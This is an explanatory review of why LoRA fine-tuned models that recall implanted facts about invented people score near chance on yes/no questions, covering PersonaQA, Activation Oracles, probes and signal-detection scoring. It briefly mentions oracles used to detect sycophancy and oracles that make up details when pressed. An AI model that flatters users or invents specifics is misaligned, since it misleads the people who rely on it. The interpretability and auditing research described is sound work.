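# Brittle knowledge in fine-tuned language models: right on open-ended questions, near chance on yes/no questions

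## Fine-tuned facts and the ways of asking about them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. Often they, or someone else, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text to give it a tone, a skill or a set of new facts.

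A language model fine-tuned on a fact can state it correctly in answer to an open-ended question, yet do little better than chance when asked whether the same fact is true. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report this in *Activation Oracles*. They noticed it while checking models they had trained on information about invented people, and described the models' knowledge as "brittle". The paper is mostly about training one language model to answer questions about another's internal states, and it covers this observation in a few lines and part of an appendix.

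### How a fact gets into the weights

Suppose the fine-tuning text contains the sentence "Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey." The model reads the sentence up to "is" and spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "hockey" gets a larger share next time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of fine-tuning as making this sum as large as possible:

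$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the text that should follow it, y_t is the token at position t in y, and y_{<t} is everything in y before that position. If the model at first gives "hockey" a probability of 2%, the word contributes about −3.9 to the sum. At 90% it contributes about −0.1, so raising its probability further can increase the sum only slightly.

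The training objective includes a term for the word "yes" after the question "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?" only if the training text contains that question and its answer. The model uses the same weights for every sentence, so training on one sentence can change its answers to questions that were not in the training text, but the objective does not reward getting those answers right.

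In full fine-tuning every weight may change, which is expensive for a large model. Many of the experiments on new facts use a cheaper method that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves the original weights frozen. Next to a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, it places two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and trains only those two. Where the layer used to turn its input x into W₀x, it now computes

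$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the output, is at most r. For a square matrix 4,096 wide and r = 32, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA about 262,000, or one sixty-fourth as many. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues used LoRA with r = 4 on two of the matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

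The trained pair of matrices is called an adapter. It holds the fact about Maria Silva only as a change in how the model processes text, not as an entry the model looks up. After training, anyone can add BA to W₀ and discard the separate matrices without changing what the model computes.

LoRA's limited capacity is a poor explanation for brittle knowledge, at least on its own, because a full adapter should lose the open-ended answers too. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this capacity by training adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on fictional pairs of names and phone numbers, and on statements that contradict well-known facts. Higher-rank adapters held more, and at any fixed rank performance fell as the number of items grew. Researchers still disagree about whether LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*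 (2026) sets out the two positions: Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that it does, while Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that it learns as much if it is applied to enough of the layers.

The form of the training text seems a more likely cause. In another experiment, Back and colleagues tested adapters with questions about 15 recent research papers and had a language model score the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter trained on the original text scored 3.2 on average, while one trained on question-and-answer pairs made from the same papers scored 5.9. The pairs contained about 50% more tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. More relevant here, some may come from training on questions, since the test also consisted of questions.

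### Why the facts are invented

To test whether a model can use a fact in a form other than the one it learned, researchers have to know which forms it learned the fact in. This is nearly impossible for real facts. The capital of France appears in training text in many forms, presumably including true-or-false quiz questions. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) say in *FictionalQA* that the difficulty of counting how often a fact occurs is one of the main obstacles to studying how models learn facts.

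Implanted facts are facts that a researcher puts into a model by later training or by editing its weights. They are usually invented or newer than the model's original training data. One invented profile, for example, describes a Maria Silva whose favourite sport is hockey. Many real people share her name, but her profile exists only in the experimenter's files, so the experimenter can search them to find exactly which sentences mentioned her sport and whether any of them was a yes/no question.

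A model can sometimes guess facts about invented people without having trained on them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues built PersonaQA, the dataset of invented people on which Karvonen and colleagues modelled their own, for *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). In its first version, the attributes suited the names, so someone with an Egyptian-sounding name tended to come from Egypt. A Llama model that had never trained on the profiles got the country right 36% of the time and the favourite sport 22% of the time. After Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, those scores dropped to 2% and 3%.

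Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem. They had GPT-4o invent events and write news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about them, along with questions. GPT-4o then tried to answer the questions without the documents, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer for their multiple-choice tests. Models trained on the documents improved on these tests. But when the researchers left a third of the events out of training, scores on questions about those events rose too, only slightly less than on the rest. Apparently the models had learned some general patterns of the fictional world. A rise in score after training is therefore weaker evidence of learned facts than it seems, unless there is a comparison set of invented facts that were left out of training.

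The same experiments distinguish verbatim memorisation, in which a model continues a training passage word for word from its opening, from factual memorisation, in which it can answer questions about facts that appeared in its training data only inside documents. Models trained on bare, structured fact sheets soon fitted them almost perfectly but improved least on the multiple-choice questions, so a near-perfect fit to the training text didn't guarantee that a model could answer questions about it. There were far fewer sheets than articles, so each was repeated more often in training, and the experiments don't show how much of the failure came from the repetition and how much from the lack of variety.

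### Four ways to ask about Maria Silva

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, work with four question formats, and most of the relevant research uses some subset of them. (They write true/false where others write yes/no; the difference is mostly one of wording.) Applied to the hockey fact, they look like this:

| Format | Question | Correct answer |
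|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | What is Maria Silva's favourite sport? | Hockey |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Maria Silva's favourite sport is ____. | Hockey |
| Multiple choice | What is Maria Silva's favourite sport? (A) cricket (B) hockey (C) tennis (D) judo | B |
| Yes/no, true version | Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey? | Yes |
| Yes/no, false version | Is Maria Silva's favourite sport cricket? | No |

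The open-ended question gives the model the person and the kind of attribute, and the model has to supply the sport. Blind guessing rarely works, though a popular sport is a reasonable guess. The fill-in-the-blank question also provides a sentence frame. When the blank is at the end, the task is nearly the same as in training, because the text before the blank matches the text that came before "hockey" in a biography. This match is lost if the blank comes first ("____ is Maria Silva's favourite sport").

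A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, which can help a model that has learned a fact but can't produce it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the format for this reason. But a model can also pick the right answer without having learned the fact. If hockey is the only one of the four sports that appeared in the fine-tuning text, the model might choose it because it is familiar, without linking it to Maria Silva. The model also has to match the sport to a letter. Liu and colleagues say that multiple-choice accuracy conflates having the knowledge with being able to use it in that format. The same problem applies to the other formats.

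The yes/no question gives away the most, since the entire fact is there in the wording. What it requires in return is rather different. "Yes" and "no" have nothing to do with sport, so the pull from "Maria Silva" and "favourite sport" towards "hockey", which is what the training strengthened, doesn't lead to the right output. The model has to relate the sport in the question to the sport it learned for this person. Familiarity won't do, because cricket may well be somebody else's favourite in the same dataset. And the false version needs a further step: no biography mentions that Maria Silva's favourite is *not* cricket, so a "no" depends on treating a favourite sport as something a person has only one of. (A model that simply answers "yes" every time will still get half of a balanced test right.)

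A paraphrase changes a question's wording but keeps its format and expected answer. For example, the answer to "Which sport does Maria Silva like best?" is still "hockey". A reformulation tests the same fact in another format, so the expected answer changes from "hockey" to "yes" or "B". A model might answer every paraphrase correctly and fail every reformulation, and a test made up only of paraphrases would not reveal this. Liu and colleagues separate the two by writing three paraphrases of each item in each format. They credit the model with a format only if it gets at least two of the three right, so that a single unlucky wording isn't mistaken for a failure on that format.

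Reformulating a question faithfully is harder than the hockey example suggests. "Which of the following is incorrect?" makes no sense without its options, and "What is the main reason for…" may have several defensible answers once the options are gone. Liu and colleagues began with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks. A panel of four language models rated 30,669 of them suitable for all the formats, and 11,842 remained after rewriting and review. Human annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that about 92% preserved the original answer, so a small part of any gap between formats could come from faulty rewrites. This is much less likely with implanted facts of the Maria Silva type, because each gives one attribute of one person and has one short answer.

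### Recall, verification and what needs explaining

Open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions test recall, where the model must produce the missing part of a fact. Yes/no questions test verification, where it must judge whether a statement is true. Multiple-choice questions fall somewhere between, since the model is shown the answer but must still pick it out.

Researchers disagree about which of these shows that a model has learned something. Karvonen and colleagues look for the right word in a free answer. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), which also implants facts with LoRA, prepares a list of candidate answers and counts the new fact as learned if the model gives it a higher total log-probability than any other candidate. The stated purpose is to separate whether the model has the association from how it phrases free text. Both choices are reasonable,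 but a fact could pass one test and fail the other, for instance if the new answer is the most probable one on the list but the model writes something that isn't on it. "Knowledge" here therefore means only what a model can answer correctly in a stated format. The experiments don't depend on whether a language model *believes* that Maria Silva likes hockey.

People usually find it easier to verify a fact than to recall it. Someone who can name Maria Silva's favourite sport can normally also say whether it is hockey, and many people who couldn't name the sport would recognise it. A model could answer such yes/no questions by recalling the sport and comparing it with the one in the question. If it recalled 80% of its implanted facts, it would say "yes" to 80% of the questions that name the right sport. It would say "no" to nearly all of those that name a wrong one, because even a wrongly recalled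 sport would seldom match the one in the question. With equal numbers of each, it would score about 90%. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained recalled over 80% of their facts but scored about 55% on yes/no questions.

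## The PersonaQA result: over 80% open-ended, about 55% yes/no

Karvonen and colleagues trained their models on invented people to test Activation Oracles. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing text. Oracles could be useful for auditing, because they might reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning even if direct questions to the model don't. To test this, the researchers needed models with known facts in their weights, and both scores come from their check that the facts were there.

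### How an oracle answers a question about Maria Silva

The test begins with the fine-tuned model, which processes a short text, "My name is Maria Silva". At every token, each layer of the model produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers copy the vectors from a layer halfway through the model. They then write a prompt for the oracle that has one placeholder token for each vector, followed by a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the copied vectors at the placeholders:

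$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here h_i is the oracle's own vector at placeholder i, v_i is the copied one, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h_i, so neither dominates the sum. The remaining layers run as usual, and the oracle outputs its answer in words.

Each oracle started as a copy of the original model, which had not been trained on the invented people. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. In 600,000, it had to predict the text just before or after the copied vectors. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions about a text, and 64,000 were questions about a chatbot's standing instructions. None of the vectors in these examples came from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle can correctly name Maria Silva's sport only from the vectors it is given at test time or by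 a lucky guess.

### Where the invented people come from

Li and colleagues, who first posted their paper in September 2025, devised PersonaQA because correct answers from systems of this kind are easy to misread. In one experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct a text from its vectors, and it reproduced the text almost word for word when given the vectors for every token. A system that can do this could recover a phrase about a New Zealand coin and then name the country's currency from general knowledge. The answer would be right, but it would reveal nothing about the model under study beyond what was already in the text. PersonaQA prevents this by using invented people, because neither the text "My name is Maria Silva" nor general knowledge contains her favourite sport.

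The original dataset has 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. A second version, PersonaQA-Shuffled, shuffles these attributes. A third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, replaces everything with invented words, so that Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays zephyrball. This rules out one more kind of guess, since naming a common sport will sometimes be right even in the shuffled version.

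Li and colleagues tested two existing methods for putting activations into words, and both scored zero for every attribute on the Fantasy version. The fine-tuned model itself did much better. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as a name followed by "is from", it completed the sentence correctly about 70% of the time on average, ranging from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres. These models could easily have had a gap between open-ended and yes/no questions too, but this test would not have shown it because it used only fill-in-the-blank prompts close to the training text.

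### Training the models

The original data was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with guidance from its creators. They used only the shuffled kind, which keeps to words that the models already handle well. Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 100 people with plausible attributes. One was Ahmed Hassan from Egypt, who liked koshari, football and backgammon. The researchers then shuffled each attribute separately across the 100 people so that nobody kept their own entry. Ahmed Hassan now came from Italy and liked jollof rice, cricket and Scrabble. (In the paper's example he still likes Arabic pop, presumably because somebody else on the list did too.)

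Claude wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, 50,000 texts in all. To vary them, the researchers rotated through 15 instructions for biographies and 20 for interviews, such as requests for a lifestyle blog profile or the "About" page of a personal website. Each text was supposed to be about 120 to 220 words long and include the person's name and every attribute word for word.

The researchers formatted each text as a single chat exchange. The user's message was just a name, such as "Name: Maria Silva", and the model's reply was one of the 500 texts about that person. They trained Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on the whole set three times, using LoRA adapters of rank 32 on all the linear layers. If Claude followed its instructions, each model processed every one of the 600 facts at least 1,500 times, so the yes/no failure is probably not due to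 too little exposure.

### The knowledge check

The fine-tuned models then answered questions in two formats. On questions like "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", all of them were right more than 80% of the time. On questions like "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", they were right about 55% of the time, which is what a model would score by reliably answering one question in ten and guessing on the rest.

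Karvonen and colleagues describe the open-ended questions as "matching the training distribution", which is only loosely true. The models learned to reply to a bare name, mostly with a narrative. Some of the interviews contained questions, since one instruction asked for a question-and-answer piece with four questions. But those questions were part of the model's reply, and an interviewer would put them to Maria Silva herself. The fine-tuning included no user questions about her in either format. The open-ended format was certainly closer to the training text, but the models still had to generalise to it, and they did. This makes the result more puzzling than if the models could handle only the format they were trained on.

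The open-ended score may slightly overstate the models' ability to answer questions. For the oracles' version of the test, Karvonen and colleagues counted an open-ended answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in it, and they accepted alternatives for about ten attributes, such as "ice hockey" for "hockey". If they marked the fine-tuned models the same way, a model that recited Maria Silva's whole biography in answer to every question about her would get full marks on all six attributes. The models had just been trained to recite biographies. They may well have given short, direct answers instead, but the paper includes no sample answers to check. Recitation would still show that a model can produce the facts when given the name, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can pick out the one fact the user wants.

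The yes/no score is harder to interpret because it is a single approximate figure, with no breakdown into "yes" and "no" answers. If half the questions were true and half false, as in the oracles' version, a model could score 55% by getting 55% of each right, which is close to chance. It could also score 55% by answering "yes" to every true question and to nine out of ten false ones, or by leaning just as heavily towards "no". A model with such a lean might distinguish true from false quite well internally and still give nearly the same answer every time.

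Something similar happens in the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "no" whatever the question. One task was to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The original oracle got 50% of these questions right, which is chance level. The researchers also measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" on each item, and calculated the probability that this preference was stronger on a randomly chosen item whose answer was "yes" than on one whose answer was "no". This probability, known as AUC, is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. The oracle scored 0.83, so it had plenty of relevant information, but its preference for "no" kept nearly all of it out of its answers.

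The models fine-tuned on PersonaQA may also lean towards one answer, but Karvonen and colleagues report only their accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from such a lean. This affects what "brittle" means here. If the models favour "yes" slightly more when it is correct than when it is not, but a stronger preference for one word outweighs that difference, then the knowledge is present and the fault is in the final choice of answer.

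Knowing the number of questions would also help. With one true and one false question for each fact, there would be 1,200, and a model that guessed would rarely score more than about three percentage points from 50%. A score of 55% would then be a small but real sign of knowledge. With 100 questions, guessing alone would often produce 55%. The paper doesn't report the number of questions or how the researchers chose the wrong sports and foods for the false ones. The main finding holds either way, because sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 55% and the roughly 90% that a model with this much recall ought to reach. But without these details, there is little point in arguing over whether the model scored near chance or at chance.

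### What the gap says about the activations

For Karvonen and colleagues, the check mattered mainly because it might explain why the oracles did poorly on PersonaQA. On open-ended questions about the invented people, the fully trained oracles for the three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%, though the extra training data made no clear difference there. The researchers suggest that the facts "may not be robustly represented in the model's activations", in which case even a perfect oracle would have had little to find.

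They support this with a result from Li and colleagues, who had trained linear probes on a related, larger dataset of 200 Fantasy people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict, in this case, a person's favourite sport or food. The probes were trained on 160 people and tested on the other 40, using the activations at the end of "My name is" and the name. They were right between 18% and 38% of the time, depending on the attribute, and 25% on average. Guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time.

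That low ceiling may not be the limit of what the model had learned. In a fill-in-the-blank test in the same experiment, the model that supplied those activations completed about 74% of the facts correctly on average. It did badly only on countries (20%) and reached 97% on sports, where the probe reached only 25%. The probe therefore missed most of what the model could produce. Perhaps the facts were hard to find in the activations for a bare name, but the probe was also weak. With 160 people and ten values, it had about 16 examples of each value, and it used the activations from only one token in one layer. Karvonen and colleagues could not train such probes on their own models because often only three to five people shared a given value.

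The yes/no result is indirect evidence about activations, because the researchers scored the models' answers and did not look at what the models computed while producing them. They also gave the oracles activations from a prompt with no question in it. Those activations might lack the sport if a model retrieves it only when a question calls for it. "May not be robustly represented" is a reasonable guess at why both the models and the oracles struggled, and Karvonen and colleagues present it only as a guess.

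### Oracles that beat the models they were reading

However, in the same appendix, Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles for Llama and Qwen scored higher than the fine-tuned models themselves on a yes/no version of the test. This is odd because the fine-tuned model has the facts in its weights, while the oracle has only some activations from a sentence that mentions a name. The researchers were surprised too, and the result held up when they varied the training settings. They suggest that the oracles may access information that the fine-tuned models have trouble using in some formats.

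The activations could still contain only a little information about the facts, provided that the oracle uses that information and the fine-tuned model makes almost no use of it. An oracle that could extract 14% of the facts, the average on open-ended questions, and guessed on all the others would score 57% on a balanced yes/no test, which is above the fine-tuned model's 55%.

The oracles also had practice with yes/no questions, an advantage unrelated to Maria Silva. These questions made up a third of their training examples, with about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. Some asked whether a statement was true, and others whether a stated relation between two things held. The fine-tuned models got no such practice while learning their new facts. They had presumably answered many yes/no questions in their original training, as chat models do, but none about these people. If practice explains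 the oracles' lead, the fine-tuned models have more trouble connecting the facts to a "yes" or "no" than learning the facts. The comparison can't settle this, since the oracles differ from the fine-tuned models in their training, their input and the task they perform.

The activation-reading oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku adds a small piece of evidence that the two formats draw on partly separate abilities. When the researchers varied its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, its scores on yes/no and open-ended tests sometimes moved in opposite directions, even though the facts it was supposed to find stayed the same.

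### What later work on oracles adds

Later research on Activation Oracles has focused on whether the oracles can be trusted, and has not explained the gap. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) argue in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that many apparent successes come from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby words. Li and colleagues had raised the same concern. Most of the oracles' training consists of predicting the text around a vector, which teaches them to do this. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that the released Qwen3 oracles give vague answers and make up details when pushed to be specific. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer correctly without using the activations.

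PersonaQA largely avoids these objections. Neither recovering the words "My name is Maria Silva" nor general ability helps the oracle name her favourite sport, so accuracy above the rate of lucky guesses has to come from the activations. But the target models are so uneven that a wrong answer is ambiguous, because the oracle may have missed the fact or the activations may not have contained it.

Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles with better training questions, vectors from several layers at once and a stronger version of the addition step. These changes raised the overall score on AObench, their new benchmark covering a range of tasks, from 0.244 to 0.435 on a scale that adjusts for chance. PersonaQA is one of the tasks, but they describe it as a test of whether an oracle can identify the instructions in a model's system prompt, which the original did not test. They did not repeat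 the knowledge check on the fine-tuned models. Their most useful contribution here is the advice to use AUC for yes/no questions, because anyone who still has the PersonaQA models could apply it directly.

A newer method might avoid the need for such a check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Researchers can then judge a description by how well the second model rebuilds the original activation from it, without knowing in advance which facts the activation contains. PersonaQA has no such independent standard. Its answer key lists the facts the researchers trained the model on, and the 55% yes/no score is a reason to doubt that the activations contain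 all of them.

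## How a yes/no reformulation test is built and scored

A yes/no score of 55%, like that of the PersonaQA models, can mean different things depending on how the researchers wrote the questions and counted the answers. Some of these choices can shift a score by more than five points, the gap between 55% and the 50% expected from guessing.

### Writing the true and false versions

Each implanted fact gives one question whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. The first might be "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?" The second should replace hockey with someone else's favourite sport from the dataset, such as cricket. Otherwise the model could reject the sport just because it is unfamiliar.

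Differences in the sports' popularity create another shortcut. Suppose 100 people share 20 sports, and 30 of them like football. The true questions mention football 30 times, but if each false question uses a randomly chosen wrong sport, the false questions mention it only about four times. A model that answers "yes" to football and guesses at random on everything else would score about 57% without any information about the individuals. Reassigning the same sports among the people for the false questions removes this shortcut, because each sport then appears equally often in true and false questions.

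Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use a stricter version of this balance to test whether models recognise when an action is worthwhile. Many of their questions come in sets of four. One set combines a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, and the model has to say whether using the tool is wise. Each tool suits one room and harms the other, so the model has to consider both. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on the wording of the questions, and it did no better than chance on situations with tools it hadn't seen. The same design would work for invented people:

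| | Hockey? | Cricket? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Silva | Yes | No |
| Ahmed Hassan | No | Yes |

A model that responds only to the name, or only to the sport, gets exactly half of these right.

Tests of real-world knowledge create their false statements differently. Liu and colleagues use the wrong options from the original multiple-choice question, which an examiner presumably chose to be tempting. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) replaces one word of a true statement with a randomly selected one, turning "Bills are commonly part of birds" into a claim about human bodies. Random replacements tend to be easier to reject, so scores from the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable.

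The test also needs equal numbers of true and false questions. If 70% were true, a model that always said "yes" would score 70%. Liu and colleagues had questions rewritten until the two labels were roughly balanced. Where this isn't possible, researchers can report balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on true questions and accuracy on false questions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, whatever the mix.

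### Choosing the answer words

The wording of the answer options also affects the result. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several wordings. When a neutral wording named both options, such as "valid" and "void", Llama-3.1-8B chose the second option 479 times. When the wording was yes/no, such as "Is this clause valid?", it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 1,391 times. The other four models also gave the equivalent answer more often in the yes/no wording, by varying amounts.

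Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The evidence for "no" as agreement comes from questions like "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and it is weaker than Braun's comparison suggests. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to the disagreement version 1,390 times, but it had picked the equivalent option 2,915 times in the neutral version. Braun compares the 1,390 with the 479 choices of the opposite option, which makes it look like an increase. All five models accepted the proposed description less often in both the agreement and disagreement versions than in the neutral one, so they may have been leaning against the description rather than towards a particular word. The double negative may also have confused them.

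Dong and colleagues have a way of telling these apart. They ask each question directly and also in reversed wordings such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model should act. From each version they estimate how much evidence in favour of acting the model needs before it accepts the action. If τ is the model's real threshold and b is its preference for the word "no", the two estimates are

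$$\tau_{\text{direct}} = \tau + b, \qquad \tau_{\text{reversed}} = \tau - b$$

b is half the difference between them, and τ is their average. Of 16 models tested this way, four seemed reluctant to act mainly because of a bias toward the word "no". The other twelve remained reluctant after the correction. A PersonaQA test could make the same correction by adding questions such as "Is it wrong to say that Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey?"

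### Reading the answer

A researcher can let the model write an answer and look for "yes" or "no" in it. This is usually easy if the model is asked for a single word, and 99.4% of the yes/no responses that Braun collected were just "yes" or "no". Liu and colleagues extract the answer with fixed rules and use a language model when the response is unclear or contradictory.

The alternative is to read the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers before it writes anything. García-Ferrero and colleagues count an answer as "True" if

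$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})} > 0.5$$

This always produces an answer, even when the model would have written an explanation or a refusal. It also shows how strongly the model prefers one answer, which the model's written answer alone does not show.

The division matters, as results in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) illustrate. The researchers fine-tuned models to label claims SUPPORTS (true) or REFUTES (false). Each label consists of several tokens, so they multiplied the token probabilities (in practice, by adding their logarithms). After training on 100,000 examples, Mistral-7B gave SUPPORTS an average probability of only 4.6% on false claims, yet it accepted about three-quarters of them. Most likely, both labels had very low probabilities and SUPPORTS was usually the higher. The 4.6% alone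 would suggest that the model had become very good at rejecting false claims, so it helps to report the total probability of the two permitted answers along with the ratio.

The two methods can also test different abilities. If the model can write at length, it might begin, "Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey, so…" and then answer correctly. A model that has to answer in one word can't write out this step. The description of a test should state which kind of answer is allowed.

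Open-ended answers are hard to score because a correct answer can take many forms. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) scored trivia answers by automatically matching them against lists of accepted answers. A human check found that this method rarely accepted a wrong answer but had a missed-match rate of 30%, mostly because the lists lacked alternative names or the model was wordy. Such misses would make the gap between open-ended and yes/no scores look smaller than it is. The problem should be milder for PersonaQA because its answers are short.

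### From a score to a share of known facts

Consider an illustrative model that knows 80% of 600 implanted facts and guesses on the rest. Each fact has a true and a false question, so there are 1,200 in all. The model gets all 960 questions about the known facts right, along with half of the other 240. Its total is 1,080, or 90%. In general, if k is the share of facts it knows, its expected score s is

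$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2s - 1$$

The second equation corrects for guessing. It converts a score of 90% back to 80% of facts known, and a score of 55% to 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 10%. The PersonaQA models score over 80% on open-ended questions, so they would know about eight times as many facts by that test as by the yes/no test. These models therefore don't fit the assumption that a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

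The correction for guessing doesn't require the guesses to be evenly split. A model that answers "yes" whenever it has to guess will be right when the correct answer is "yes" and wrong when it is "no", so its total on a balanced test is the same as with evenly split guesses. The correction fails if the bias toward one answer is strong enough to override facts the model has learned.

Open-ended scores have a guessing baseline too when several people share an attribute. If 15 of 100 people like football, a model that has learned only which sport is most common can answer "football" every time and score 15%. With g as the baseline, the corrected share is

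$$k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

A score of 80% then becomes about 76%. This correction is much smaller than the one for yes/no questions, and it could not account for the PersonaQA gap. The baseline should come from a model that has learned how popular each sport is, because fine-tuning teaches this too. An untrained model may guess less accurately.

Some of any difference from 50% will be luck. For 1,200 independent questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is

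$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1200}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points, which puts a score of 55% about three and a half standard errors above guessing.

Real questions are seldom fully independent, though. A model that has confused Maria Silva with someone else may get several questions about her wrong, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Laubrock (2026) deals with a similar problem in *Represented but misread*, a study of whether models can tell human writing from AI writing. Several of the study's AI texts derive from the same human original, so he keeps each original and its derivatives together when estimating uncertainty. A test on invented people could likewise resample people, each with all their questions, instead of single questions.

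### Separating sensitivity from a lean towards "yes"

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgments, measures a lean towards one answer separately from the ability to tell true statements from false ones. It treats each statement as giving the model some amount of evidence, and assumes that the model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of true items that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false items that get one. Dong and colleagues give the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and the threshold or criterion, c:

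$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. It is 0 at 50%, about 0.84 at 80% and about 1.28 at 90%. A model that can't tell true from false has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the model leans towards "yes", and a positive c means it leans towards "no".

These three made-up models all score 55% on a balanced test:

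| Illustrative model | "Yes" on true items | "Yes" on false items | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to "yes" | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| No lean | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Leans to "no" | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | +1.06 |

By this measure, the two models that lean toward one answer tell true from false better than the model without a lean, though their lean hides this. All three score well below the model that knows 80% of the facts and guesses evenly on the rest. That model would say "yes" to 90% of true items and 10% of false ones, for a d′ of about 2.56.

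De Lima and colleagues provide real examples of the same pattern. Before any fine-tuning, they gave six models 999 claims based on two fact-checking datasets, some reworded to sound more authoritative or emotional, for instance. The d′ values below follow from the published rates:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Share of "supports" answers | False claims rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.1% | 25.3% | 79.5% | 0.26 |
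| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.8% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4% | 62.2% | 44.2% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.6% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.5% | 72.9% | 36.0% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.9% | 87.9% | 19.1% | 0.58 |

The balanced accuracies differ by less than five points, while the share of "supports" answers ranges from 25% to 88%. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are half a point apart in accuracy, but Mistral's d′ is twice as high. People also lean towards "yes" on this material. In the same study, 120 participants made 2,400 judgments on an equal mix of true and false claims, without looking anything up. They called 63% of the claims accurate, and correctly judged 70% of the true ones but only 45% of the false ones.

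Even so, a d′ from a single pair of rates needs some caution. When a model says "yes" to every true item, z(H) is infinite. A common fix appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. It adds half a "yes" to the count and one to the number of items:

$$H^* = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{N + 1}$$

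and does the same for F. The result then depends on the size of the test. A model that says "yes" to all true items and to 90% of false ones again scores 55%. Its corrected d′ would be about 1.9 with 600 items of each kind and about 1.1 with 50 of each.

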